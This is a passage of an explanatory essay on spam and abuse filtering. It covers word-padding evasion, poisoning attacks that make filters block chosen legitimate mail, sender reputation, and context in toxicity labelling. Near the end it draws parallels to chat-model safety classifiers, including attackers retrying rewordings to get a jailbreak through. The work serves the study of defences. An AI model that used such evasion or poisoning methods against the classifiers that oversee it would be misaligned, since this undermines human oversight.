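After the padding, the ordinary filter misses all 451 spam messages and still blocks ten legitimate ones. If the provider lowered the threshold until the filter also blocked the padded version, it would stop all the spam but also block all 13 legitimate messages. The filter designed for padding stops all 451 spam messages and blocks only three legitimate ones. It lets the unpadded pitch through because a spammer would have padded it, so the sender is probably honest.

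Dalvi and colleagues found the same pattern in real messages from the linguists' mailing list, 481 of which were spam. With a penalty of 10 for each wrong block, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. After the simulated spammer added words, naive Bayes missed all 481. The filter adjusted for these additions missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. Synonym swaps were harder to counter. Naive Bayes missed 408 spam messages, while the adjusted filter missed 164 and blocked one legitimate message.

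These results depend on the spammer behaving as predicted. In the invented case, a spammer who didn't pad the messages would get all 440 past the adjusted filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows everything about the filter except that someone has adjusted it. A cautious provider would block both versions of the pitch and again lose all 13 legitimate messages.

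Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds. When the spammer could only add words, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. The padding words became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail and the spammer dropped them. The filter then began treating them as signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to using them.

### How many words it takes

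Lowd and Meek calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They trained two filters, one naive Bayes and the other a form of logistic regression, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled before May 2004. They set both to a false-positive rate of 10% and tested them on 10,000 messages from the following week.

Adding random dictionary words to a spam message made it look more suspicious, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words could get spam past the filter, but it took between about 850 and 2,100 of them. Words that were common in ordinary writing but rare in spam worked much better, and an attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed even fewer words.

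| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts with spam, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| About 3,000–4,000 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| About 62,000–69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Logistic regression missed 31% fewer ordinary spam messages than naive Bayes at the same false-positive rate, so a test on past mail would have favored it. But it was easier to fool, because it gave some words very large weights, and an attacker who found those words needed only a handful of them to get spam through.

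The false-positive rate was far too high for a real mail service, as it was in Yih and colleagues' tests on Hotmail messages. Lowd and Meek briefly tried a lower rate of 5% and found the filters more vulnerable. This makes sense because spammers need less padding to get a message past a filter that requires more evidence before blocking it. A filter set to protect legitimate mail as carefully as Gmail's does would probably be even easier to fool if it relied on words alone.

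The researchers considered making the filter's results partly random, so that test messages would reveal less. But an attacker could average out the noise by sending more tests, and the added randomness would make the filter misclassify other people's mail. The only defense the researchers found effective was frequent retraining.

Lowd and Meek tested retraining by padding the spam in half of the test mail, adding that half to the training data with extra weight, and trying the retrained filters on the other half. Before retraining, padding had let through 63% to 87% of the spam that naive Bayes used to block, and more than 99% of what logistic regression used to block. After retraining, both filters caught about as much padded spam as they had caught ordinary spam before the attack, and they did equally well on unpadded spam. Lowd and Meek compared the filters at the same false-positive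 rate, so the recovery didn't come from blocking more legitimate mail.

In the experiment, though, the simulated spammer kept drawing from the same list of 1,000 words, while a real one could look for new words after each retraining. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words.

### When the attacker wants good mail blocked

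Retraining means learning from mail sent by strangers, some of whom may want the filter to learn the wrong thing. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how an attacker could use this to make a filter block legitimate messages. The attacker sends emails full of words that the victim's correspondents use. The victim correctly marks these emails as spam, and after the next retraining the filter treats those words as evidence of spam, whoever sends them.

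Under Graham's 2002 formula, p = s ÷ (s + 2g), a few emails can be enough to corrupt a word's score. Here s is the word's frequency in spam and g is its frequency in legitimate mail. Suppose a supplier's name appears once each in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages. The name gets the minimum spam probability, 0.01, which makes it excellent evidence that a message is legitimate. If 101 attack emails that mention the supplier are then added to the spam, s rises to 101 ÷ 5,101, or about 0.0198, while 2g stays at 0.008. The spam probability jumps to 0.71. Rare words such as names and technical terms are the easiest to corrupt, and they are also the words that make a personal filter good at recognizing its owner's mail.

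Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on SpamBayes, a free filter that used a refined version of Graham's method. In the broad version of the attack, each email contained about 90,000 words taken from internet discussion groups. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. But the emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A size limit would have made this version much harder to carry out.

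The targeted version is harder to notice. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants to keep competing bids from reaching a customer and fills spam with the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. In the test, the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed only 30% of the words in the message to be blocked. This changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages, though there were only 20.

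False positives can therefore be an attacker's goal. A rival bidder wants the filter to block one particular message, while a spammer may want it to block so many good messages that the victim turns it off and sees the advertisements again. A provider that measured only how much spam got through could miss both attacks, because they had little effect on how the filter handled spam.

Nelson and colleagues tried two defenses. One measured how each new email would affect the filter's accuracy on a small sample of known mail, and left out of training any email that lowered it too much. It identified every broad attack email without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't recognize the targeted attack emails, because they make the filter misclassify a message that hasn't arrived yet. The other defense reset the filter's thresholds after each training. It stopped the filter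 from classifying legitimate mail as spam during the broad attack, but left nearly all the real spam in an "unsure" category for the user to sort.

An earlier proposal, described in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), was to treat as neutral any word that an attacker could easily guess. This would protect common words, but not the name of a supplier that a competitor already knows.

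### Recognizing a misspelling the first time

Retraining always comes after the first wave of a new trick. A filter can avoid some of that delay if it reads text in a way that the trick doesn't disrupt. Google attempted this with RETVec, which turns words into numbers that a neural network can process.

Many language systems split text into pieces from a fixed list, so a single changed letter can turn a familiar word into a string of unfamiliar pieces. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits. A small neural network then compresses these 384 digits into 256 numbers.

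The researchers trained this network on words from 157 languages, along with copies in which they had randomly inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped characters. The training rewarded the network for giving similar numbers to different versions of the same word. A spam filter that uses RETVec can therefore match a new misspelling to the word it resembles. It is also less likely to treat an accidental typo as an unfamiliar word.

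RETVec gives only partial protection. In a test on news articles, automated attacks that altered characters changed the classifier's answer 44.8% of the time with RETVec and 71.3% of the time with SentencePiece, a common way of splitting text into pieces. RETVec was weakest against deleted characters.

Bursztein and colleagues also replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in a model that forms part of Google's spam filter. With the false-positive rate held at 0.80%, recall rose by about 0.51 percentage points, enough to catch 38% of the spam the older version had missed. This implies that the share of missed spam fell from about 1.3% to 0.8%.

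Google (2023) said the change in Gmail had improved the spam detection rate by 38% and cut the false-positive rate by 19.4%, while the model needed 83% less time on Google's AI chips. The 38% is probably the research paper's figure, so it refers to missed spam and doesn't mean that Gmail caught 38% more spam. Google didn't say what the false-positive rate was before or after. If it had been the 0.05% reported in 2018, the change would have kept about one more legitimate message in 10,000 from being marked as spam.

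### What legitimate senders paid

Spammers' tricks can hurt honest senders if providers respond with stricter filters, as Graham found with his hand-written rules. In the invented case, lowering the threshold raised the number of lost messages from 10 to 13.

Retraining on padded spam avoided that problem in Lowd and Meek's experiment, and RETVec apparently reduced it in Gmail. In both cases, the filter became better at telling spam from legitimate mail, which changing the threshold can't achieve. Retraining does this only if the provider gets fresh, correctly labeled examples quickly and the disguised spam still differs from legitimate mail in some way the filter can measure. If the filter can't measure a difference, it must either deliver the spam or block legitimate mail, such as the messages from the three honest senders in the invented case, which contained the pitch and both padding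 words.

It is hard to tell how much legitimate mail Gmail has blocked since 2023, because Google's later figures mostly describe the spam it stops. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reported that a new language model trained on spam and scams blocked 20% more spam than before. Users also reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026) reported that Gmail blocked 100 million phishing attempts (messages that try to trick people into revealing passwords or other private information) a day.

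Senders' own measurements offer weak evidence that Gmail may have become too strict. Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* that the email company Validity found the share of mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of 2026. The share could also have fallen because senders sent more mail that nobody wanted, and the percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

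A faulty Microsoft update in November 2026 did clearer harm. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *已修复：微软承认Outlook误拦正常邮件，被拒邮件需重新发送* (2026), reported that a change to Microsoft's anti-spam rules had made its servers reject some legitimate mail to Outlook.com, Hotmail and related addresses. The problem began by November 5, and mail was flowing normally again on November 9, after Microsoft had withdrawn the change. Some senders received notices that they lacked the records that prove where a message comes from, even though their records were valid. The update may not have been a response to a new spam trick. Its effects were worse than those of an overfull junk folder, because the servers had rejected the messages before delivery. Microsoft couldn't restore them, and recipients had to ask the senders to send them again.

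## Judging the sender instead of the text

A spammer can reword a message in seconds, but the message still has to come from a computer, and it usually carries a domain name (the part of an address after the @). Mail providers therefore began keeping records of who had sent spam. By 2009 most large providers used such records to identify spam, according to MAAWG (2009), an industry group that fights email abuse. The records help catch spam that looks innocent and protect good mail that looks suspicious. They work largely because spammers have to send enormous numbers of messages, which isn't true of everyone who might misuse a chat model.

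### Blocklists

A blocklist is a shared list of internet (IP) addresses that have recently sent spam. When a computer connects to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up the computer's address and can refuse the message without reading it. The Composite Blocking List, for example, listed addresses identified through spamtraps, which are mailboxes that exist only to attract spam. In 2008 it held four to six million addresses at any time.

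Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how quickly this list added the computers in Storm, a network of infected machines that criminals used to send spam. Of 40,864 computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest appeared within an hour and a half. Most mail domains accepted a smaller share of a computer's messages after it was listed, though other defenses may have contributed.

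A blocklist can also stop innocent people's mail, because several senders may share an address. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) points out that one organization's spam can hurt the reputation of every other organization at its address. One address in the Storm data belonged to a university network and had 19 infected computers behind it. Blocking that address would also have stopped any honest mail sent through it. A typical Storm computer also went on and off the blocklist five times, apparently in large part because of maintenance glitches.

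Spammers responded by sending from computers that weren't on any list yet. Kanich and colleagues say blocklists drove the growth of large networks like Storm. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, has made addresses even easier to replace. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, writes that criminals can now "burn IPs like paper" and that the reputation of domains and content matters more.

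### Proving who sent a message

A domain is a better thing to keep records on, but email originally let anyone put any domain in the "From" line. Three systems now make this harder:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the sending computer. A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the message's return address and checks whether the connecting computer is on it.
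- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a digital signature. The sender's server signs each message with a private key, and the domain's owner publishes a matching public key. The receiving server uses the public key to confirm that the domain signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts.
- DMARC checks the name that the reader sees. Without it, a spammer could pass SPF with their own domain while showing a bank's domain in the "From" line. DMARC requires the visible domain to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail, which can ask receivers to do nothing, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

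None of these checks shows that anyone wants the message, and Singaraju and Kang note that spammers were among the first to adopt them. *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, by Wong, includes a chapter for spammers with headings such as "Buy your own domains" and "Reuse an expired domain".

Gmail's early figures show that a proven identity was, by itself, weak evidence that a message was good. Metro (2007), in *Gmail's spam filtering*, reports that Gmail could authenticate about 74% of good messages and 40% of spam, so a good message was only 1.85 times as likely to pass as a spam message. If half of all mail were spam, a message that passed would have a 65% chance of being good.

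eWeek nevertheless argued that spammers who authenticated their mail were "playing right into our hands". Once a spammer has proved that a message comes from a certain domain, the provider can hold it against that domain's later mail. The good record of an honest domain also becomes safer to rely on, because strangers can no longer easily borrow its name.

### How Gmail scores a sender

Google's Bradley Taylor described Gmail's method in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006). According to Metro's summary, each sender gets a score from 0% (all its mail is spam) to 100% (none is). The score combines the filter's past verdicts on the sender's mail with users' clicks on "Report spam" and "Not spam".

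As a simplified example, suppose a domain sends 10,000 messages, and the filter delivers 9,000 and marks 1,000 as spam. Users then report 600 of the delivered messages and rescue 100 from the spam folder. This leaves 8,500 good messages, for a score of 85%.

In Metro's example of how the scores might be used, Gmail treats mail from senders below 5% as spam, delivers mail from senders above 80%, and uses a text filter only for those in between. Most senders fell outside that middle range. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes Taylor's score of 98.2 for eBay, which was high enough for Gmail to deliver its mail. Legitimate companies with careless mailing habits often scored below 90.

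Accepting mail from senders with a good record, without filtering its text, can prevent many false positives. In *A Zero Spam Mail System* (2019), a mailing-list discussion, someone who had run a small mail service said it accepted 90% of its good mail this way and sent the rest to SpamAssassin. If a text filter wrongly blocks 1% of the good messages it checks, skipping the filter for 90% of good messages lowers the overall rate to 0.1%. The real improvement may be smaller, because mail from less established senders is probably harder to classify.

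A provider also has to decide how quickly a score should change. Singaraju and Kang's proposed system uses a weighted average, which in simplified form is:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × share of good mail in the latest period

Suppose a domain with a perfect score of 1 is hijacked and starts sending only spam. With α at 0.9, its score is 0.9 after one period and 0.48 after seven. With α at 0.5, the score falls to 0.5 after one period and below 0.01 after seven. The higher α protects a company that sends one bad mailing, but it also gives a hijacker more time to use the company's reputation to send spam.

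New domains have no record. Singaraju and Kang point out that a high starting score would help spammers who keep buying domains, while a low one would block honest newcomers. They favor making senders earn trust over many periods. This takes spammers more time and money, but it also makes honest newcomers wait.

### What the clicks are worth

In the passage that Buchheit quotes, Taylor argued that domains with scores near zero really were spammers, because users who disagreed would have clicked "Not spam". But Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen acknowledge in *The War Against Spam* that many users hardly ever look in the spam folder. If all of a sender's mail goes there, a lack of "Not spam" clicks may only mean that nobody looked. Because the filter's own verdicts count toward the score, an early mistake can sustain itself. The filter marks a message as spam, the sender's score falls, and the low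 score sends the next message to the spam folder too.

If a provider treats every unreported message in the inbox as good, and fewer than half of recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of that spam will teach the filter to let it through. Google used rules of thumb to choose which unlabeled messages to learn from. Users also disagree about what is spam, particularly among newsletters, so one person's verdict on a sender can override the general score for that person's own mail.

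Some reports are dishonest. Cloudmark, whose filter ACM Queue describes, gave its reporters trust ratings of their own, so that reports from reliable people counted more. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor simulated attacks on a similar system and found that the damage stayed within reasonable limits unless the attacker controlled most of the provider's accounts. The simulated attackers followed a simple model, so real ones might do more damage.

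Google also held back information that would have helped honest users. Sorting the spam folder by how spam-like each message looked would have made mistakes easier to find. But spammers regularly test whether their messages get delivered, and they would have learned from the order how close each message had come to reaching the inbox.

### Rules for bulk senders

In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail, and the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

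In February 2024, Google introduced stricter rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that these senders must authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe. They also need a DMARC policy, though it can be the weakest kind, which asks receivers to do nothing about failures. An earlier version of the FAQ says that senders lose access to "mitigations", meaning help with delivery problems, if users report more than 0.3% of their mail as spam, or more than 15 of every 5,000 messages.

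Google introduced the penalties gradually, starting with temporary delivery failures, and in November 2025 began issuing more temporary and permanent rejections. Twilio, which sends email for other businesses, reproduces one rejection notice for a message whose "From" domain didn't match the domain that passed SPF or DKIM.

Tech360.tv reported that Google announced in October 2024 that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practices. Valimail, which sells authentication services, cites Google's figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, or roughly a billion fewer a day up to the announcement. For comparison, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day before the rules began.

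These results show that senders complied, which helps a system that depends on knowing who they are. But spammers can comply too, so the results don't show how much less spam people received, nor do they show how much wanted mail the rules stopped.

### What spam earns

Kanich and colleagues also found out how much money Storm's spam made. They ran eight of the relay computers that passed orders to Storm's infected machines, and changed the links in some of the spam to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites. They counted each visit to the copied pharmacy's purchase page as a sale, without collecting payment details.

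Over 26 days, Storm tried to send about 348 million pharmacy messages through these relays. Mail servers accepted an estimated 83 million of them, or 24%. The messages led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 sales. That is about 0.08 sales per million messages Storm tried to send, compared with Graham's upper estimate of 15 replies per million.

The sales would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have earned around $7,000 a day. They warned against applying their sales rate to other spam because the rate came from one campaign and very few purchases.

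The profit margin was thin. Revenue was just under $8 per million messages, and the spammer probably had to give about half of it to the pharmacy business. Hiring someone to send a million messages cost a little under $80, about 20 times what the spammer would have kept. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the advertisements for themselves rather than for clients, and that even modest new defenses might hurt them.

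Recipients lost far more than spammers gained. Graham assumed that deleting a message takes a second, so a message sent to a million people takes up about 278 hours of their time. Filters spare people most of that work, but they cost money too. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the roughly $200 million that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide.

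Cutting off payments was another possible way to make spam unprofitable. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) discusses a study in which researchers bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Spammers could replace a website or domain quickly and cheaply, but setting up a new account to accept card payments usually took days or weeks. After the study appeared, the Norwegian parent of one of the banks confirmed that it had dropped the customer involved. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the accounts would end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before and much of their mail didn't sell anything directly.

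### Text or sender?

In 2002, Graham expected filtering by message text to be the most effective single measure against spam. He argued that spammers could get around any other barrier but always had to deliver their message. He had considered being stricter with mail from unknown addresses, but old friends often wrote from new ones. He therefore valued lists of known senders mainly because they saved computing time.

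Gmail instead looked first at the sender's record and used the text mainly for unclear cases. In the 2019 mailing-list discussion, Google's Brandon Long wrote that the system had grown and now used machine learning for "some edge cases", but that Taylor would still recognize it. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists IP addresses, domains, authentication and user feedback among Gmail's signals. It doesn't mention wording, though the list isn't complete.

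This is partly because Graham designed his filter for one person. According to ACM Queue's article, text filters work best for a single user, and most services combine them with other methods. Even Graham's filter relied partly on information about the sender, since the headers it read included server names and the routes messages took.

Graham was right, though, that spammers would find ways around checks on the sender. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers opening thousands of accounts with reputable free email services, so that their messages arrived authenticated and from a trusted domain. The services tried to stop automated sign-ups with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people can solve more easily than computers. Spammers paid people to solve them, or tricked people into solving them to reach something they wanted to see. When a domain sends both spam and a lot of good mail, its reputation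 can't separate the two. RETVec also reduced missed spam, which shows that reading the text still matters.

Most published accuracy figures for Gmail's spam filtering come from Google, and they cover the whole system, so they don't show how much each method contributes. Two older measurements came from outside Google, one from Kanich and colleagues' test accounts and the other from the email marketing company Lyris. Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006) reports that Lyris signed up for large numbers of newsletters and counted how many failed to reach the inbox.

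| Year | Gmail result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 44% of newsletters missed the inbox in one quarter, 2.97% in the next | Lyris, reported by Virus Bulletin |
| 2008 | About 0.007% of Storm's pharmacy spam reached the inbox | Kanich and colleagues |
| 2018 | 0.05% of good mail blocked, 0.1% of spam delivered | Google, reported by Bursztein |
| 2022 | More than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware blocked | Google, reported by Kumaran |
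| 2023 | More than 99.9% blocked, nearly 15 billion messages a day | Google, reported by SiliconANGLE |

Only the 2006 and 2018 figures measure harm to legitimate mail. They aren't comparable, because newsletters are much harder to classify than most personal mail, and some subscribers no longer want them. The 2022 and 2023 figures are consistent with the 0.1% of missed spam that Google reported in 2018. If Google blocked 15 billion messages a day and missed 0.1% of spam, about 15 million spam messages would still reach inboxes daily. The true number could be higher, since Google depends partly on users to report the spam it misses.

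### When one success is enough

A filter that stops 95% of a spammer's messages also prevents about 95% of the sales. In the Storm campaign, that would have left one or two of the 28 sales. But someone who wants a single dangerous answer from a chat model can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be slightly better than even after 14 attempts and about 90% after 45. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one request will probably block a close rewording, but the attacker can try very different wordings.

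Spammers also leave many traces because they have to send so many messages. On average, one pharmacy sale took as many messages as about 2,000 of Storm's computers handled during the study. But an attacker who succeeds with the first request from a new chat account has no bad record to find. The provider could close accounts after one blocked request, though that would punish honest users for false positives. A determined attacker may also open another account, since spammers have opened thousands of email accounts. Identity checks would make opening new accounts harder.

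Chat accounts would also be difficult to score fairly. With no recipients to correct its mistakes, the classifier would largely determine an account's score by itself. A virologist whose ordinary questions often trigger a biology classifier would build a bad record entirely from false positives. If the service used that record to judge later questions, it would block even more of them.

Account history is more useful against people who need to send many prompts, such as someone testing thousands of them to find a reliable jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets a model past its safeguards). It can also help honest users, much as a domain's good record helps keep a company's mail from being blocked. A long history of legitimate virology work is some evidence that the next virology question is harmless too. But a trusted account becomes more valuable to a thief as the provider allows it to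 ask more.

A percentage score also hides rare but serious misuse. An account with 999 harmless requests and one request for help with a biological weapon would score 99.9% on Gmail's scale, higher than eBay's score.

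## Abuse filters on social platforms and the first tests of context

A sender's record is a good guide to spam because spammers send so many messages. It helps less with insults and threats, since a single message can do real harm and its sender may have posted only harmless things for years. Social platforms still had to judge the text, and whether a sentence is abusive often depends on who says it to whom and what somebody said just before. From 2020 onward, several research teams measured how much the preceding comment matters. In the first test, seeing that comment changed only about 5% of people's judgments, but this included more than a third of their judgments that a comment was toxic.

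### The same words from a friend

An advertisement for pills means much the same thing in any inbox, but a slur can be an attack, a quotation in a news story, a victim's account of what a stranger shouted, or banter. *Q3 One Pager* (2022), from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gives "jokes between friends" as an example of what the company was trying not to take down by mistake.

Abuse can also consist entirely of harmless words. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (Gao and Huang, 2017) describes a comment on the Fox News website that read "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa", misspelled Spanish for "no work, no beer". It appeared under a news story about work requirements for food stamp recipients, where it implied that Latino immigrants abuse the program. A filter given only the comment would have had almost no evidence that it was abusive.

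### Facebook's early system

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes Facebook's first large defense against abuse, software that checked every action on the site, about 25 billion a day, for phishing, spam, fake accounts and unwanted friend requests. It combined the text of a message with information about behavior, such as how often people had posted a link in the past hour, how many pages the sender and recipient both liked, and whether recipients had marked earlier messages as spam.

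One of its rules moved a message to the spam folder only if all of these conditions held:

- The message contained at least one link.
- A classifier for fake accounts gave a score above 0.41.
- A classifier for bad links gave a score above 0.74.

A new user who shared a safe link would pass, and so would an established user who shared a dubious one. Stein and colleagues found that narrowing a classifier with rules like this could raise its precision a lot while reducing its recall only slightly.

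Facebook's engineers also preferred evidence that was hard for attackers to change. When phishers began hiding their text behind punctuation and pictures, Facebook looked at their internet addresses instead, which forced them to rent networks of hijacked computers. Speed mattered more than accuracy in some attacks. The engineers would rather respond today with a 2% false-positive rate, when an attack had affected 1,000 users, than respond tomorrow with a 1% rate, when it would have reached 100,000.

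To check its classifier for mistakes, Facebook sometimes let a small group of users take actions the classifier would have blocked. If the classifier had labeled a friend request as unwanted, for example, engineers could see whether the recipient rejected it. A chat provider would find it hard to do the same with dangerous requests, because the test would let through the requests it is trying to block.

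Most of this evidence is little use for detecting insults, which don't require a link, a fake account or bulk mailing. When someone reported a friend as abusive, Facebook sometimes encouraged the two to talk it over, which makes sense because they knew far more about the quarrel than any classifier did.

### Perspective and the words it learned to distrust

Perspective, by contrast, scored only the text. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built it with Google's abuse team and offered it free to publishers and platforms. A website sent a comment and got back a score for how likely readers were to find it "toxic", meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021).

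Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's last day as December 31, 2026, and says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

Toxicity classifiers of this kind were well known for giving high scores to harmless comments that contained words often used as insults. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied one trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people there often used it as an insult. If 10% of all comments were toxic, 60% of the comments containing "gay" would have been toxic. A classifier trained on such data will give a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man".

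To measure the problem, the researchers filled simple sentence templates with different identity terms and compared each term's false-positive rate with the overall rate. They then added harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the affected words, until those words were no more common in toxic text than expected. This narrowed the gaps between terms, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. Astroware's later pairing of harmful and harmless prompts follows the same logic.

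Dialect was harder to fix. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained classifiers on existing collections of labeled tweets and used a separate model to estimate each tweet's dialect. On one collection, the classifier called 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users. The labels were part of the problem. When the researchers told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Balancing the training data can't help much if the people who labeled the tweets misunderstood them.

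Later attempts to correct this bias had mixed success. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, found that existing methods did little to stop classifiers from associating African American English with toxicity. Correcting the labels to account for dialect worked better, but the study demonstrated this only with artificial labels. Groups were still complaining about platforms in 2025, when the digital rights organization EFF pointed to reports that Meta's moderation mistakes included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. Those mistakes may have had causes other than the wording of the posts.

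### Showing people the previous comment

If raters misjudge comments because they lack context, showing them the conversation should change their labels. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested this with 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group of paid raters saw each comment alone, while a separate group also saw the comment it replied to and the discussion's title. Three people in each group judged every comment, and the researchers averaged their answers.

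The researchers had first shown raters more of the conversation, but the raters tended to ignore all of it. So the researchers showed only the previous comment and made raters say whether it was more or less toxic than the reply, which forced them to read it.

The two groups disagreed about 13 of the 250 comments, or 5.2%. Nine looked toxic only in context and four looked toxic only without it. Since the group without context called 11 comments toxic and the other group called 16 toxic, the full results must be:

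| | Toxic in context | Not toxic in context |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic when read alone | 7 | 4 |
| Not toxic when read alone | 9 | 230 |

Suppose a moderator had removed every comment that looked toxic by itself, and that the judgments made in context are correct. Four of the 11 removals would have been mistakes, a precision of 64%, and the moderator would have caught only seven of the 16 toxic comments, a recall of 44%. Yet the moderator would have judged 94.8% of all comments correctly, compared with 93.6% for someone who never removed anything.

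The numbers are small, and some of the 13 differences may be ordinary disagreement between two sets of three people. But the table shows how context can matter a great deal to the people whose comments are blocked while barely changing an average. The same is true in chat. In the invented service with a million requests, a classifier that used context to avoid all of its roughly 500 wrong blocks would raise its accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

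### Classifiers that saw the context and didn't improve

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half of them judged in context, and trained several classifiers with and without the previous comment. None improved consistently when given it. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, Perspective scored 79.3 when given the comment alone and 81.9 with the previous comment added in front. The uncertainty on each score was almost three points, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. For a classifier based on BERT, a language model from Google, most versions that included the previous comment scored slightly lower than the version without it.

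The researchers thought that context-dependent comments were too rare for the classifiers to learn from, and too rare for failures on them to affect the scores. The first reason is more convincing. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments judged in context were toxic, so each classifier was trained on at most about 90 of them and tested on about 30 at a time. The second reason is weaker because the scores measured how well a classifier ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, and most toxic comments in the small experiment were toxic only in context. A classifier that recognized those should have scored quite a lot higher. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the small dataset and the classifiers of 2020 than about whether context is useful.

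### Looking where context matters

Some of the same researchers next looked for individual cases that an average hides. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 comments from news sites that ten raters had already judged in isolation, and had five new raters judge each one alongside the comment before it. One example is "Keep the hell out", which sounds hostile on its own but was a reply to someone asking for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

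When each comment is classed as either toxic or not, 94.7% of the labels stayed the same, almost exactly the share in the Wikipedia test. Xenos and colleagues call the two results consistent, but they aren't, because the direction of the change was different. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%, while on Wikipedia context had mostly made comments look worse. Part of the fall could come from the change in group size, because an unusually strict rater is more likely to turn up among ten people than among five.

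Perspective's average error over all 10,000 comments was about the same with and without the previous comment. But on comments where context shifted the raters' scores by at least 20 percentage points, its error was clearly smaller when it was given the previous comment. It still did worse on these comments than on ordinary ones, probably because its training labels came from people who had seen no context.

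The team also trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, how much context would change people's judgment of it. They used it to pick 250 comments from a pool of about two million, and the selection contained clearly more context-dependent comments than a random sample. A platform could save moderators time by using such a model to decide when they need to read the conversation.

In heated discussions, context matters far more often. For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), Yu, Blanco and Hong collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments, each pair containing at least one word from a list of hateful words. Raters labeled each reply as hate, neutral, or "counter-hate", meaning that it objected to someone else's hate. Seeing the previous comment changed 38.3% of the judgments.

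"You're a sick person", for example, looked like hate by itself, but like an objection once raters saw the sexual insult it answered. Of the replies that were counter-hate in context, 18.7% had looked like hate in isolation, compared with 9.7% of the neutral ones. A filter that judged replies without context as these raters did would be about twice as likely to block an objection to abuse as a neutral reply. The published percentages also imply that about 36% of the replies that looked hateful in isolation weren't hateful in context, which is close to the four in 11 from Wikipedia. Cybersecurity defenders face a similar risk of being blocked in chat.

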